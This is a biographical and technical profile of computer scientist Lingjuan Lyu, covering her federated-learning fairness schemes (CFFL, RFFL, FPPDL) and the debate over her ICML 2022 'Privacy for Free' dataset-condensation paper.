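# Lingjuan Lyu's career, from federated-learning research to leading privacy work at Sony AI

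## Education, research posts and the move to Sony AI

Lingjuan Lyu, who also writes her surname Lv, is a computer scientist who works on privacy in machine learning. In 2021 she founded the privacy-preserving machine learning (PPML) team at Sony AI, Sony's AI research arm, and she has led it since. On the newest version of her homepage, which mentions a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Lyu gives her title as Global Head of Computer Vision and Privacy-preserving Machine Learning at Sony. Sony AI used a narrower title in a July 2025 interview in its *Sights on AI* series, calling her head of the PPML team in the Imaging and Sensing Flagship, its programme for cameras and image sensors.

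Lyu came to Sony after chip design in China, a doctorate in Melbourne, research fellowships in Canberra and Singapore, and a job at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group. Most public information about this path comes from Lyu or Sony. Her papers offer a partial check, because authors state their employer on the first page.

### Four ideas behind the research

In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their raw data. In each round, a participant such as a phone, bank or hospital trains the current model on its own data and sends back only the changes. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of several banks that jointly build a model to predict the creditworthiness of small firms.

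The updates can themselves leak information about the data, so researchers often add differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of an algorithm's output only slightly. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. An algorithm M meets the guarantee if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

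A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee, and δ bounds the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if one patient joins a hospital study, the probability of any published result rises by at most about 11%.

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

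Memorization occurs when a model reproduces items from its training data exactly or almost exactly. For example, an image generator given a caption may produce a near copy of a photograph it was trained on.

### Robots, watermarks and chips

In the 2025 interview with Sony AI, Lyu said her research began with humanoid dancing robots and robust watermarking, which hides a signal in an image so that its owner can later prove where it came from. She dated her first paper on protecting intellectual property to 2011. Coursalytics' *Lingjuan Lyu*, a commercial directory's copy of her homepage from about 2022, lists among her awards a first prize in a humanoid robot dance competition for college students in Anhui Province. The 2011 paper is missing from the computer-science bibliography dblp's *Lingjuan Lyu*, which begins in 2016, possibly because she signed earlier work as Lv.

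She then took a master's degree on secure chip design at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Her homepage gives no dates for it, but the copy at Coursalytics lists a full scholarship from the academy for 2011 to 2014 and another from SIMIT, the academy's microsystems institute in Shanghai, so she very probably did the degree in those years.

The dates of her early jobs in industry are vaguer. On her newest homepage, Lyu writes that she worked at the Australian National University, IBM, Cadence Design Systems (an American maker of chip-design software) and Spreadtrum (a Chinese designer of phone chips) "a decade ago". In a version from about mid-2024, she wrote that she "interned" at IBM and Cadence, and did not mention Spreadtrum. Cadence and Spreadtrum would be natural places for a student of chip design to intern.

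However, "a decade ago" can't be right for the whole list. A decade before late 2025, Lyu was a doctoral candidate in Melbourne and held no Australian fellowship. She was at IBM later, in late 2017 and early 2018, according to *Selected Impacts*, another page of her site. The phrase is best read as loosely covering everything before Ant Group.

Lyu's current homepage lists "17+ years" of experience in technology and engineering. That would reach back to about 2008, three years before her master's scholarship began, so the figure must include time as a student. According to Sony AI's staff profile, *Lingjuan Lyu*, she spent more than eight years in academia and industry before joining the company in 2021. Eight years earlier was 2013, so this total also includes all of her doctorate.

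### The Melbourne doctorate

Lyu's doctorate is in electrical and electronic engineering. According to dblp, she submitted her thesis, *Privacy-preserving machine learning and data aggregation for Internet of Things*, at the University of Melbourne in 2018. The Internet of Things consists of meters, sensors and appliances that send readings over a network. In Sony AI's profile of her, *Meet the Team #2* (2021), she dates her privacy research from 2015, when she was already a doctoral candidate.

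Smart electricity meters were one of her main cases. A supplier needs to know how much power a district uses, but a single household's readings show when its members are at home and what they are doing. In *Privacy-preserving aggregation of smart metering via transformation and encryption*, Lyu, Law and colleagues (2017) describe a conflict between users, who are willing to publish sensitive readings for specific purposes, and an aggregator they do not trust, which wants to run queries on the combined data.

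A year later, Lyu, Nandakumar and colleagues (2018), in *PPFA*, addressed the same conflict by adding a layer of intermediate computers, called "fog" nodes. Sending data uses a lot of a small device's energy, so each meter reports only to a nearby fog node. The node calculates statistics for its neighbourhood, and the supplier combines these local results into an overall figure. The system adds random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to limit what anyone can learn about one household, and splits the work of generating that noise among several parties.

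Federated learning poses a problem similar to that of combining electricity readings from meters. Someone needs a combined result but should not see the individual contributions, which in federated learning are changes to a model. Lyu began working on this problem in federated learning before she finished her thesis. In 2017 she published a paper with Xuanli He, Yee Wei Law and Marimuthu Palaniswami on privacy-preserving collaborative deep learning, which applied the method to recognizing human activities.

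It is not entirely certain who supervised Lyu. She names Ben Rubinstein as her main supervisor in the old homepage text at Coursalytics, which is the only source for a name. Rubinstein co-authored the 2018 fog paper, but none of the other five papers that dblp records for her between 2016 and 2018. Palaniswami co-authored all six, and Law four. This suggests that Palaniswami had a large part in directing the work, perhaps as a second supervisor, though co-authorship alone can't establish it.

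Another co-author of the fog paper, Karthik Nandakumar, had a longer-lasting role in Lyu's career. He had been at IBM's research laboratory in Singapore since 2014 and worked on biometric identification, computer vision and blockchain. Lyu was at IBM near the end of her doctorate. On *Selected Impacts*, she writes that while there she became the first person to propose collaborative fairness, the principle that a participant who contributes more to federated learning should receive a better model. She does not state which IBM site she joined, but Singapore is a reasonable guess because Nandakumar co-wrote the papers that followed. IBM also gave her a PhD fellowship, which she acknowledges in a 2020 paper.

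### Canberra, Singapore and Ant Group

Accounts of Lyu's career between her thesis and Sony differ. In its 2021 profile, Sony AI listed three earlier posts, as an expert researcher at Ant Group and as a research fellow at the National University of Singapore and the Australian National University (ANU). The current homepage does not mention Singapore. On *Selected Impacts*, Lyu also writes, "Before Ant Group, I worked at ANU", which a reader could easily take to mean that she held no post between the two.

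*How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, July 2020) gives Lyu's address as the Department of Computer Science at the National University of Singapore, and the biography at the end describes her as "currently a Research Fellow" there. The revised text of the 2019 paper on federated deep models gives the same address. She therefore held the Singapore post in mid-2020. Its absence from the homepage looks like an abridgement, since the older text at Coursalytics includes both fellowships and adds that the Singapore one concerned federated learning.

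The Australian fellowship is less well documented, and no source dates it. It was at "Level B3", a grade that Lyu equates with lecturer or assistant professor, in the Australian National University's Research School of Computer Science. It most likely fell between her 2018 thesis and the Singapore post. A paper on privacy-preserving prediction gives this guess some support, since she posted it in October 2019 with Law and with Kee Siong Ng, who worked at the university's Software Innovation Institute.

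The author list of the 2019 paper on federated deep models changed over the same period. dblp lists an early version from June 2019, under a different title, by Lyu and five others, including Nandakumar. By the time the journal version came out in 2020, Ng had joined the list, as had Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

Han Yu became one of Lyu's main collaborators in these years. In March 2020, the two wrote a short survey of threats to federated learning with Qiang Yang. In December, Lyu, Yu and five others wrote a longer survey of attacks on federated learning and defences against them, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), which a journal published in 2024. In the 2021 profile, Lyu told Sony AI that she had come to see deep neural networks as useful but "very fragile". She said they were vulnerable both to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts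 the training, and to evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output.

Lyu worked with Xinyi Xu on fairness among participants. They wrote a paper on the subject with Qian Wang in August 2020, and another on their own that November about making a federated system both fair and robust. They wrote a third with four other authors for NeurIPS in 2021. Nandakumar continued to work with Lyu on fairness papers in 2019 and 2020.

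In two other partnerships, she worked on topics outside federated learning. She studied backdoors with Xingjun Ma, then at Deakin University in Australia, and others. Backdoors are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. She worked on language with Xuanli He, a co-author since her Melbourne years, first studying differentially private representations of text and then, in 2021, the theft of language models through the interfaces that companies sell access to.

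Lyu moved to Ant Group, which runs the mobile payment service Alipay, sometime after July 2020. She led a federated-learning team whose main project pooled signals from several business units to detect fraud. She can't have joined much later than the first half of 2021, because Ant Group's security department gave her a prize that year and she was at Sony by November. She therefore spent at most a little over a year in the job.

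### Building the team at Sony

The earliest public trace of Lyu at Sony is the profile of 29 November 2021, in which Sony AI described her as a senior research scientist and team leader working in Beijing. She said that she was "currently building" the PPML team and wanted more people to join it, and that her aim was to put privacy and security into Sony's products. On *Selected Impacts* she writes that she built the team "from 0-1", meaning from nothing. The 2021 profile partly supports this, since it shows that she was still recruiting.

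Chen Chen, one of the first recruits to Lyu's team, recalled in Sony AI's *Meet the Team #8* (2023) that he had interned on the team for nearly a year and a half before becoming an employee. He received his doctorate from Zhejiang University in December 2022. If he started the full-time job soon afterwards, his internship began around the middle of 2021, which helps date the team's beginning. He and Lyu posted a paper in August 2021 on an attack that reconstructs private attributes of a participant's data in federated learning.

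The same profile also covers two scientists who worked with Chen in Zurich. Nidham Gazagnadou arrived in April 2022 from Télécom Paris, with a doctorate in applied mathematics. He had come across federated learning while studying optimization, and said that a French government adviser's report and the publications of the country's data-protection authority drew him towards privacy. Weiming Zhuang worked for two years as a software engineer on large distributed systems before his doctorate at Nanyang Technological University, where he took up federated learning in 2019.

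Lyu's mid-2024 homepage places the team in the United States, Zurich and Tokyo, as do the two later versions. None of them lists Beijing, where she had started.

Lyu told Sony AI in 2025 that the team's goal for its first two years was to build the most trustworthy "sensing platform" it could, meaning software for cameras and image sensors that learns from what they record without gathering the recordings in one place. The work combined federated learning, privacy-preserving computer vision and AI that runs on the device itself. Its internal customer was Sony Semiconductor Solutions, the group's maker of image sensors. In 2023 the team expanded its work to image generators and compact models that serve many vision tasks.

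Lyu's titles reflected that change after some delay. In mid-2024, her website listed her as head of the PPML team at Sony AI and Sony Research and as an adjunct professor at Zhejiang University, a post that later versions of the site omit. In mid-2025, it listed her as head of both PPML and vision foundation models at Sony Research. The site later called her "Global Head", with computer vision placed before privacy. Her Sony AI staff profile still listed her as head of the PPML team in a version that includes papers from 2025.

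Zhuang has been Lyu's closest partner at Sony on federated learning. They worked on training several models at once without overloading small devices (2023), on learning from participants whose images come from different domains (2024), and on COALA (2024), a software platform for federated learning that covers 15 vision tasks. He is also the first author of Argus, the team's compact vision model. Chen Chen has worked with Lyu on a wider range of topics, including defences against participants who send false updates and memorization in image generators. Vikash Sehwag and Lyu looked for hidden watermarks in generated images and traced images back to the model that made them. He also led the project to train an image generator cheaply. Michael Spranger was a co-author on that project and on Argus. He had earlier worked with Lyu on two 2023 papers, one on federated learning from unlabelled data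 and one on adapting a model after deployment with little memory.

Leading a team changed how she publishes. She was first author of all six papers dblp lists from 2016 to 2018. On many of the Sony papers she is listed last, where computer scientists usually put the senior member of a group. Her output also rose steeply, with 18 conference papers up to the end of 2021 and 83 more by May 2025. In November 2021 Sony AI credited her with over 40 papers in leading conferences and journals, while dblp lists 29 through that year, plus two book chapters. Papers already accepted for 2022 or earlier ones under the name Lv could account for part of the gap.

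## Rewarding participants in federated learning by what they contribute

In ordinary federated learning, all participants receive the same model. Lyu's example of why this can be a problem is a group of banks that jointly predict the creditworthiness of small firms. The largest bank usually brings the most data, so it helps its rivals more than they help it, and it may lose customers as a result. It might therefore hold back its best data or refuse to join. Lyu used this example in several papers and credited it to a 2019 book by Qiang Yang, Han Yu and others.

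Under collaborative fairness, participants who contribute more receive a better model, rather than money as other researchers proposed. Lyu also wanted to stop free-riders, who upload random numbers to get the finished model without contributing.

### The claim to have been first

Lyu says she proposed collaborative fairness while she was at IBM. The earliest public paper on it, *Towards Fair and Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning with Blockchain* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019), dates from June 2019, about a year and a half later. Nandakumar of IBM was a co-author, which is consistent with her account, but only her account supports the earlier date.

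In the revised version of that paper, Lyu and colleagues claimed only to be the first to achieve collaborative fairness in federated learning by adjusting how good a model each participant gets. In July 2020, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) described another paper as the first to consider fairness in collaborative deep learning. A month later, Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) wrote in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* that their work "initiates the research on collaborative fairness". These papers can't all be first, but their claims conflict mainly with one another, and Lyu is the lead author of each.

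*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the idea of using models as rewards to a 2020 paper by Sim and colleagues. If the June 2019 version of Lyu's paper already contained the idea, as its title suggests, she published it first.

### How the 2020 algorithm works

The simplest version of the idea is CFFL, short for Collaborative Fair Federated Learning, from the August 2020 paper. All participants start with the same model, and a central server runs each round as follows:

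1. Each participant trains its model on its own data and caps extreme values in the resulting update. It uploads either the whole update or only the largest 10% of the changes.
2. The server tests each upload separately. It adds the upload to a copy of a model and measures the accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that it keeps for testing.
3. The server divides each accuracy by the sum of all the accuracies. This gives a score x, which it turns into a reputation c = sinh(αx), with α = 5.
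4. It averages the new reputation with the participant's previous one, half and half, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. It removes any participant whose reputation is below a threshold. If participants hold different amounts of data, the threshold is a third of an equal share. If they hold different numbers of classes (such as different digits), it is a sixth.
6. It combines the uploads and gives each remaining participant part of the result, starting with the largest changes. A participant with a higher reputation and more data (or more classes) gets a larger part.

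The hyperbolic sine function, sinh, rises almost linearly for small inputs and exponentially for large ones, so it widens the gaps between good and bad scores. Lyu and her co-authors call it a "punishment function".

For example, take three participants with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The function turns these into about 6.05, 2.13 and 1.18, which are shares of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.13. Averaging then pulls the shares towards each participant's past reputation. The threshold is a third of one third, or 0.11, so the third participant only just stays in. If all three hold equal amounts of data and keep these shares, the first receives the whole combined update, the second about 35% of it and the third about 19%. If the third holds half as much data as the first, it receives about 10%.

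The punishment weakens as the group grows. In a group of three, doubling a score from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly triples the reputation. In a group of 20, where the average score is 0.05, doubling that score little more than doubles the reputation. Lyu and her co-authors used α = 5 for every group size, so there was barely any punishment in their largest experiments.

The CFFL paper also reports that the method always found and removed a free-rider early in training, but gives no figures. The formula suggests that detection depends on the task. With ten possible answers, a guessing model is right about 10% of the time, and its reputation quickly drops below the threshold. With two equally common answers, it is right half the time. If four honest participants reach 80% accuracy on such a task, the free-rider's share is about 0.12, well above the threshold of 0.07.

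### Measuring fairness

Lyu and colleagues measure fairness as the Pearson correlation, across participants, between standalone accuracy and the accuracy of the model each participant finally receives. Standalone accuracy is how well a participant's model does if it trains alone, and it stands in for the participant's contribution. The correlation is 1 if the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, about 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

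In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, Xu and Lyu (2021) give an example in which three participants contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 are in the right order but score about 0.91 for fairness, because the third participant gave far more than it got back. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score exactly 1.

However, correlation ignores the size of the differences in reward. Final accuracies of 90.1%, 90.2% and 91.0% would also score 1 against those contributions, even though the largest contributor would be less than a percentage point ahead. A scheme could also score 1 while leaving every participant worse off than if they had trained alone.

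### What the experiments found

The 2020 experiments used two public datasets, MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Adult (census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year). Lyu and her co-authors split the data unequally among 5, 10 or 20 simulated participants. For MNIST, each participant had an average of 600 images. They compared CFFL with training alone, with FedAvg (the standard method, in which a server averages the updates and everyone gets the same model) and with an older method in which participants share only selected changes.

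The table shows results for CFFL when participants upload 10% of their changes and do not train before collaborating. Each accuracy figure is for the best model in the group. The figure for training alone is for the same participant.

| Dataset and participants | Fairness, CFFL | Fairness, FedAvg | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, CFFL | Accuracy, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 90.30% | 91.83% | 93.62% |
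| MNIST, 10 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 90.88% | 93.00% | 95.32% |
| MNIST, 20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 90.64% | 93.25% | 96.26% |
| Adult, 5 | 0.98 | −0.03 | 81.93% | 81.96% | 82.58% |
| Adult, 10 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 82.31% | 82.63% | 83.14% |
| Adult, 20 | 0.81 | −0.34 | 82.07% | 82.72% | 83.16% |

The fairness comparison with FedAvg means little. The correlation used to measure fairness is undefined if everyone gets the same model, so Lyu and her co-authors had participants take turns uploading and downloading, which produced slightly different models. FedAvg's scores mostly reflect these accidental differences. CFFL's scores do show that stronger participants got better models, as intended.

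The accuracy results are less encouraging for the large bank. On MNIST, the best participant gained 1.5 to 2.6 points over training alone but scored 1.8 to 3.0 points below FedAvg. On Adult, it gained at most 0.65 points over training alone. The bank might still accept a slightly worse model if its rivals' models were even worse.

In Xu and Lyu's 2021 system, RFFL (Robust and Fair Federated Learning), the server checks how closely the direction of each participant's update matches that of the combined update, instead of using a validation set. It changes reputations slowly, giving 95% of the weight to past rounds and 5% to the current round.

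Xu and Lyu also reran CFFL, and it did much worse than in 2020. With ten participants holding unequal amounts of MNIST data, average accuracy was 85% under CFFL, 88% for training alone and 95% under RFFL. When participants held different numbers of digits, CFFL averaged 34%, against 53% for training alone. With five participants and unequal amounts of data, CFFL's fairness score was 0.18, compared with 1.00 in the 2020 paper. The second study used a different neural network and training schedule, which may explain part of the gap, but the size of the drop suggests that CFFL is fragile.

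### Removing the central server

CFFL followed a more elaborate system, FPPDL (Fair and Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning), which Lyu developed in the 2019 paper and its revision. FPPDL has no central server. Participants rate one another and record their exchanges on a private blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls.

Before the collaboration starts, each participant trains a generator that produces artificial examples under differential privacy. The participant sends some of these to the others, who label them with their own models. A participant earns credibility when its labels agree with the majority's. It also starts with points according to how much it is willing to share, earns more when others download from it, and spends one point for each number it downloads from someone else's update. For example, in a group of four, a participant that shares 10% of a model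 with 100,000 parameters starts with 30,000 points.

Three layers of encryption protect the updates. In the first, each participant adds random numbers that cancel out across the group, so a recipient can work out the sum of the updates it receives but not any single one. The second layer encrypts the result with a fresh key, and the third encrypts that key so that only the intended recipient can decrypt it.

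Lyu and colleagues write that participants need not trust each other or any third party. However, they suggest getting the random numbers either from a trusted dealer or from a protocol in which the participants compute them jointly. Only the joint protocol would be consistent with their claim, because the dealer would be a third party that participants have to trust.

In tests, FPPDL was almost as accurate as training on pooled data. With 50 participants holding unequal amounts of data, its best model classified 94.89% of house-number photographs correctly, compared with 95.44% for a model trained on pooled data and 82.31% for a participant training alone. Fairness fell as the group grew, from 0.98 with four participants to 0.72 with 50 on MNIST, using the same type of network. Each participant also has to send encrypted updates to all the others, so the system suits a few organisations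 better than millions of phones. Lyu and her co-authors acknowledge that a malicious participant could behave well while the others rate it and then send harmful updates.

### Objections and later evidence

CFFL's server needs a validation set that represents everyone's data. The 2020 experiments set aside 10% of the training examples for this, but rival banks would have to agree on such a set without pooling their customers' records. RFFL solves this problem.

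CFFL and RFFL both leave a privacy problem unsolved because the server examines each participant's update. A malicious server may be able to reconstruct private data from updates, as Sony AI's *Recent Breakthroughs Tackle Challenges in Federated Learning* (2023) explains. Lyu's survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* covers privacy attacks as well as poisoning, and warns of adversaries both inside and outside the system. One common defence, secure aggregation, shows the server only the sum of all updates, so it can't score participants individually. FPPDL avoids this conflict by having participants rate each other on artificial examples, but it requires a much more complex system.

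It is also unclear whether these systems measure contribution correctly. Standalone accuracy is only a proxy, since a small hospital that treats a rare disease might train a poor model alone and still have the data the others most need. FPPDL and RFFL have a similar weakness, because both favour participants who agree with the majority. Lyu and her co-authors argue in the FPPDL paper that a participant whose data is completely different would not help the others anyway. That is reasonable, but less so for data that is merely unusual. Xu and Lyu concede that RFFL has trouble telling a subtle attacker from an honest participant with little or poor data. In one test with more attackers than honest participants, RFFL removed the honest ones.

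The best test of CFFL on realistic data is in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used 259,480 patient records to predict pancreatic cancer and treated each of the 50 US states as a participant. CFFL scored 0.53 for fairness. Its average accuracy was 69.57%, slightly below the 70.41% that states averaged alone. Its best model reached 73.26%, compared with 76.27% for the best state alone. CFFL's contribution scores also tracked standalone accuracy less closely than a simple count of each state's data did.

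Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which scored 0.78 for fairness and 71.23% for average accuracy. FedAvg did not beat training alone either, so this was a hard case for federated learning in general. But the scheme has failed at its main purpose if the best-placed participant can get a better model by training alone.

A more principled measure is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the improvement each participant brings over every order in which participants could join. Lyu and her co-authors rejected it in 2020 because the computation grows exponentially with the number of participants. Researchers now use approximations, but *FedRandom* (2026) describes the resulting scores as unstable and proposes taking more samples to steady them. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, used Shapley values to measure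 how much participants helped a model cope with noisy data, resist attacks and treat groups equally. No participant was best at all three, so rewarding accuracy alone would miss some useful contributions.

The most basic objection is that participants with little data get worse models. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, criticize the CFFL paper for this. They argue that a "low contributor" may lack resources rather than goodwill, and that if a hospital gets a poor model, its patients suffer. They also found that only one of 26 papers on collaborative fairness ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. CFFL fits this pattern, since its motivating example is bank lending and one of its two datasets is handwritten digits.

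Xinyi Xu, who co-wrote the CFFL paper, later raised a similar concern. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023), Lin, Xu and colleagues observed that existing schemes make the "rich get richer" and discourage participants with fewer resources. They proposed a method to balance fair rewards with equality.

Xu and Lyu had defended unequal rewards in 2021 by pointing out that participants are often competitors. Clinical trial data, for example, is expensive to collect, and researchers who pay for it may not share it if everyone gains equally. This is a good argument as long as the weakest participants still do better than they would alone. They did in the 2020 experiments, but in the 2021 rerun and on the patient records, even the average participant did no better than it would have alone.

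Part of the dispute is about what "fairness" means. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) list seven meanings, including rewards that match contributions and a model that works about equally well for everyone. A system usually can't maximize both. Research on the first kind continues in papers such as *CoRe-Fed* (2026), which gives more weight to participants whose data representations match the shared model, but also to those who have taken part less often.

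### Use at Ant Group and Sony

Lyu says her team's fraud-detection project at Ant Group was the first practical use of privacy-preserving risk modelling in the company's security and risk management group, which had more than 1,000 people. The project linked Alipay with other units of Ant Group and Alibaba. She writes that it "largely helped improve" fraud detection, but gives no figure. She does not mention giving better models to units that contributed more. The units may not have needed such an incentive, because affiliated companies have less to fear from one another than rival banks do. She also says collaborative fairness is used in several companies' products, but does not name them.

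At Sony, the team turned to other problems. In its 2023 overview, Sony AI listed five priorities for federated learning, including unlabeled data, security and better software platforms, but not rewarding participants. One of its main examples was a network of city cameras that learn to deal with traffic and, unlike companies, do not compete for market share.

COALA is an open-source federated-learning platform that the team released in 2024. Zhuang, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *COALA* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with Lyu as last author. It supports 15 vision tasks, including object detection, face recognition and estimating a person's pose. Researchers can also use it to simulate participants that train different models, or whose data lacks labels, comes from different environments or changes over time.

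The tests used public datasets and, in most cases, FedAvg. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy with 100 participants was 90.90% when each had a similar mix of categories and 84.08% when the mixes differed. Uneven data had less effect on object detection in driving scenes. With 100 participants, the detection score was slightly higher for uneven data, at 32.07 against 30.71, possibly because the participants chosen for training happened to hold more images.

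Starting from a large pretrained model almost removed the problem of participants having different mixes of images. Zhuang and colleagues adjusted only about 0.05% of such a model's parameters and reached 97.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether the mixes were similar or not. It was harder to overcome differences in where the images came from. When each participant had a different source, such as photographs or drawings, the shared model worked noticeably better for some participants than for others.

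## The 2022 award paper, its critics, and her other honours

Lyu's most prestigious prize is an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022 for *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022). ICML gives the award to "strong representatives of solid theoretical and empirical work in the field", according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022). It chose ten papers that year. The first author, Tian Dong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did the work as an intern at Sony AI, and Lyu was the last author.

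Dong, Zhao and Lyu claimed that a technique for making training faster also protects privacy, with no added downside. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (September 2022) that the evidence did not support this. Most of their objections hold up, although later tests support one of the original paper's narrower findings.

### How distribution matching works

Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model nearly as well. Dong and colleagues imagined a shop that wants a cloud service to train a model on pictures of its customers. The shop could condense the pictures and upload only the synthetic images. If the method works, an attacker can't learn that a particular person visited the shop.

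They mainly studied distribution matching, which Bo Zhao, the second author, had introduced with Hakan Bilen in 2021. It handles each class of images, such as horses, separately:

1. Start with m synthetic images, which are either random noise or copies of real images.
2. Create a neural network with random weights and run the n real images and the m synthetic ones through it. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
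3. Average the features of the real images, and do the same for the synthetic ones.
4. Adjust the pixels of the synthetic images to bring the two averages closer together.
5. Repeat with a new random network.

In symbols, the method looks for synthetic images s that minimize the following quantity, averaged over random networks ψ:

‖ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(sⱼ) ‖²

The argument for privacy is that each real image affects the result only through an average, so one of 5,000 horse images has a weight of 1/5,000. Averaging doesn't protect the images used as starting points, and Dong and colleagues warned that an attacker can still identify those.

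### The claimed bound and its assumptions

Dong and colleagues proved their main theorem for linear networks, which only add and scale pixel values. For these networks, distribution matching shifts every starting image by the same amount, the difference between the average real image and the average starting image.

Removing one of n real images moves the real average, and therefore each synthetic image, by an amount proportional to 1/n. A model trains on m synthetic images, so the total effect on its training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is proportional to m/n. Dong and colleagues concluded that one record changes the distribution of trained models by O(m/n). For 5,000 real images and 50 synthetic ones, m/n is 1%.

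The O notation omits a constant that depends on image size and on how steeply the loss changes. The theorem therefore doesn't give a value for ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy. Dong and colleagues said they could claim only its order of magnitude.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that training picks a model at random, with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), so that models with lower loss are more likely. Dong and colleagues justified this by pointing to the randomness in real training. But Carlini and colleagues recognized the formula as the exponential mechanism, a standard algorithm for differential privacy, whose ε is twice the range of the loss. If the loss for each record lies between 0 and 1, training this way on the uncondensed data already has an ε of 2.

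The proof thus assumes much of the privacy it is supposed to establish. Condensation would still strengthen the guarantee under this assumption, but ordinary training doesn't choose models this way.

Carlini and colleagues also argued that the linear version is useless. If the starting images are a random sample of real ones, the two averages already nearly match, so the "synthetic" images are almost exact copies of real images. If the starting images are noise, the result is noise centred on the average real image. This criticism is slightly too strong, since Dong and colleagues reported about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear network and noise, where guessing gives 10%. However, the version people would actually use reaches 59%, and Dong and colleagues offered only a partial argument and some checks on small networks for that version.

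### The scoring error

Dong and colleagues trained models on condensed data and ran membership inference attacks on those models. They reported the attack advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 1.06% (±1.20 points) when the synthetic set was 1% of the original size and was initialized from noise. It was 92.80% for models trained on a random subset of the real images.

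Dong and colleagues scored the attacks on different groups of records, so comparing these numbers directly does not establish that condensation removes almost all of the risk. For the condensed data, they compared members of the training set in general with records outside it. For the random subset, they scored only the images in the subset and an equal number of images left out of it.

For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 records are members, and the defender trains a model on only 10 of them. An attacker recognizes those 10 and guesses that all the other records are outsiders. Over all 1,000 records, the attacker is right 510 times (the 10 plus the 500 actual outsiders), which is 51% accuracy, or an advantage of 2%. Scored only on the 10 training records and 10 outsiders, the same attacker is right every time, and the advantage is 100%.

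Dong and colleagues took their comparison images from the members left out of the subset rather than from non-members. This makes little difference, because the model was trained only on the subset.

When Carlini and colleagues scored the random subset on the full population, its advantage fell from 92.8% to 1.6%, where the maximum possible was 2%. The difference between 1.6% and 1.06% is well within the margin of error, so by this measure, discarding nearly all the data protects privacy about as well as condensing it.

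Dong and colleagues did disclose the change. They wrote that they "vary a little bit the attack setting" for the subset, and in the same table they gave a fairer comparison with condensed images that had started as real ones:

| Dataset | Advantage, random subset | Advantage, distribution matching from real images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 64.20% |
| CelebA (faces) | 84.00% | 47.00% |
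| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 21.00% | 83.67% |

Carlini and colleagues described the two methods as comparable in this setting. This is only loosely true, since condensation leaked less on two datasets and far more on the third. Either way, an attacker with an advantage of 47% or more is a serious threat.

The low score for condensation from noise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same test found an advantage of about zero (−0.58% on CIFAR-10) for models trained on images from an ordinary generator with no privacy protection. A stronger attack, which Carlini had helped to develop, did little better than chance against condensed data. That is better evidence, but still an average over all the records.

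### Accuracy, guarantees and the worst case

The title's description of privacy as "for free" is hard to reconcile with the low accuracy. Distribution matching reached 59% on CIFAR-10, while the best models trained on all the data exceed 96%.

Carlini and colleagues compared it with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits how much each record can influence a training step and then adds noise. Earlier researchers had reached 64% and 66% accuracy with DP-SGD at ε = 2. Carlini and colleagues used the same network as Dong and colleagues and reached 61% at ε = 8. The attack advantage was 2.8%, which they considered within the margin of error of the 1.06%.

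They also reported a run with 77% accuracy and an advantage of 3.0%, but its ε was above 5,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Even ε = 8 gives a weak guarantee in theory, because it allows one record to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. The runs at ε = 2 are the best evidence for their case, because those runs combine higher accuracy with a real guarantee.

Dong and colleagues had tried to measure their method's privacy on the ε scale used for differential privacy. They calculated an "empirical" ε of 2.30 from the results of the stronger attack on FashionMNIST. They then compared condensation with generators that add noise to achieve differential privacy. Models trained on condensed data were 85.1% accurate, compared with 51.9% for models trained on data from one such generator at ε = 10.

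However, an attack can only show that a method leaks at least a certain amount, and a better attack might find more. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that their figure was not equivalent to a real ε, but still used it to argue that condensation was the better option. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that an attack can look weak on average over a whole dataset and still identify every member of a group that makes up 10% of it.

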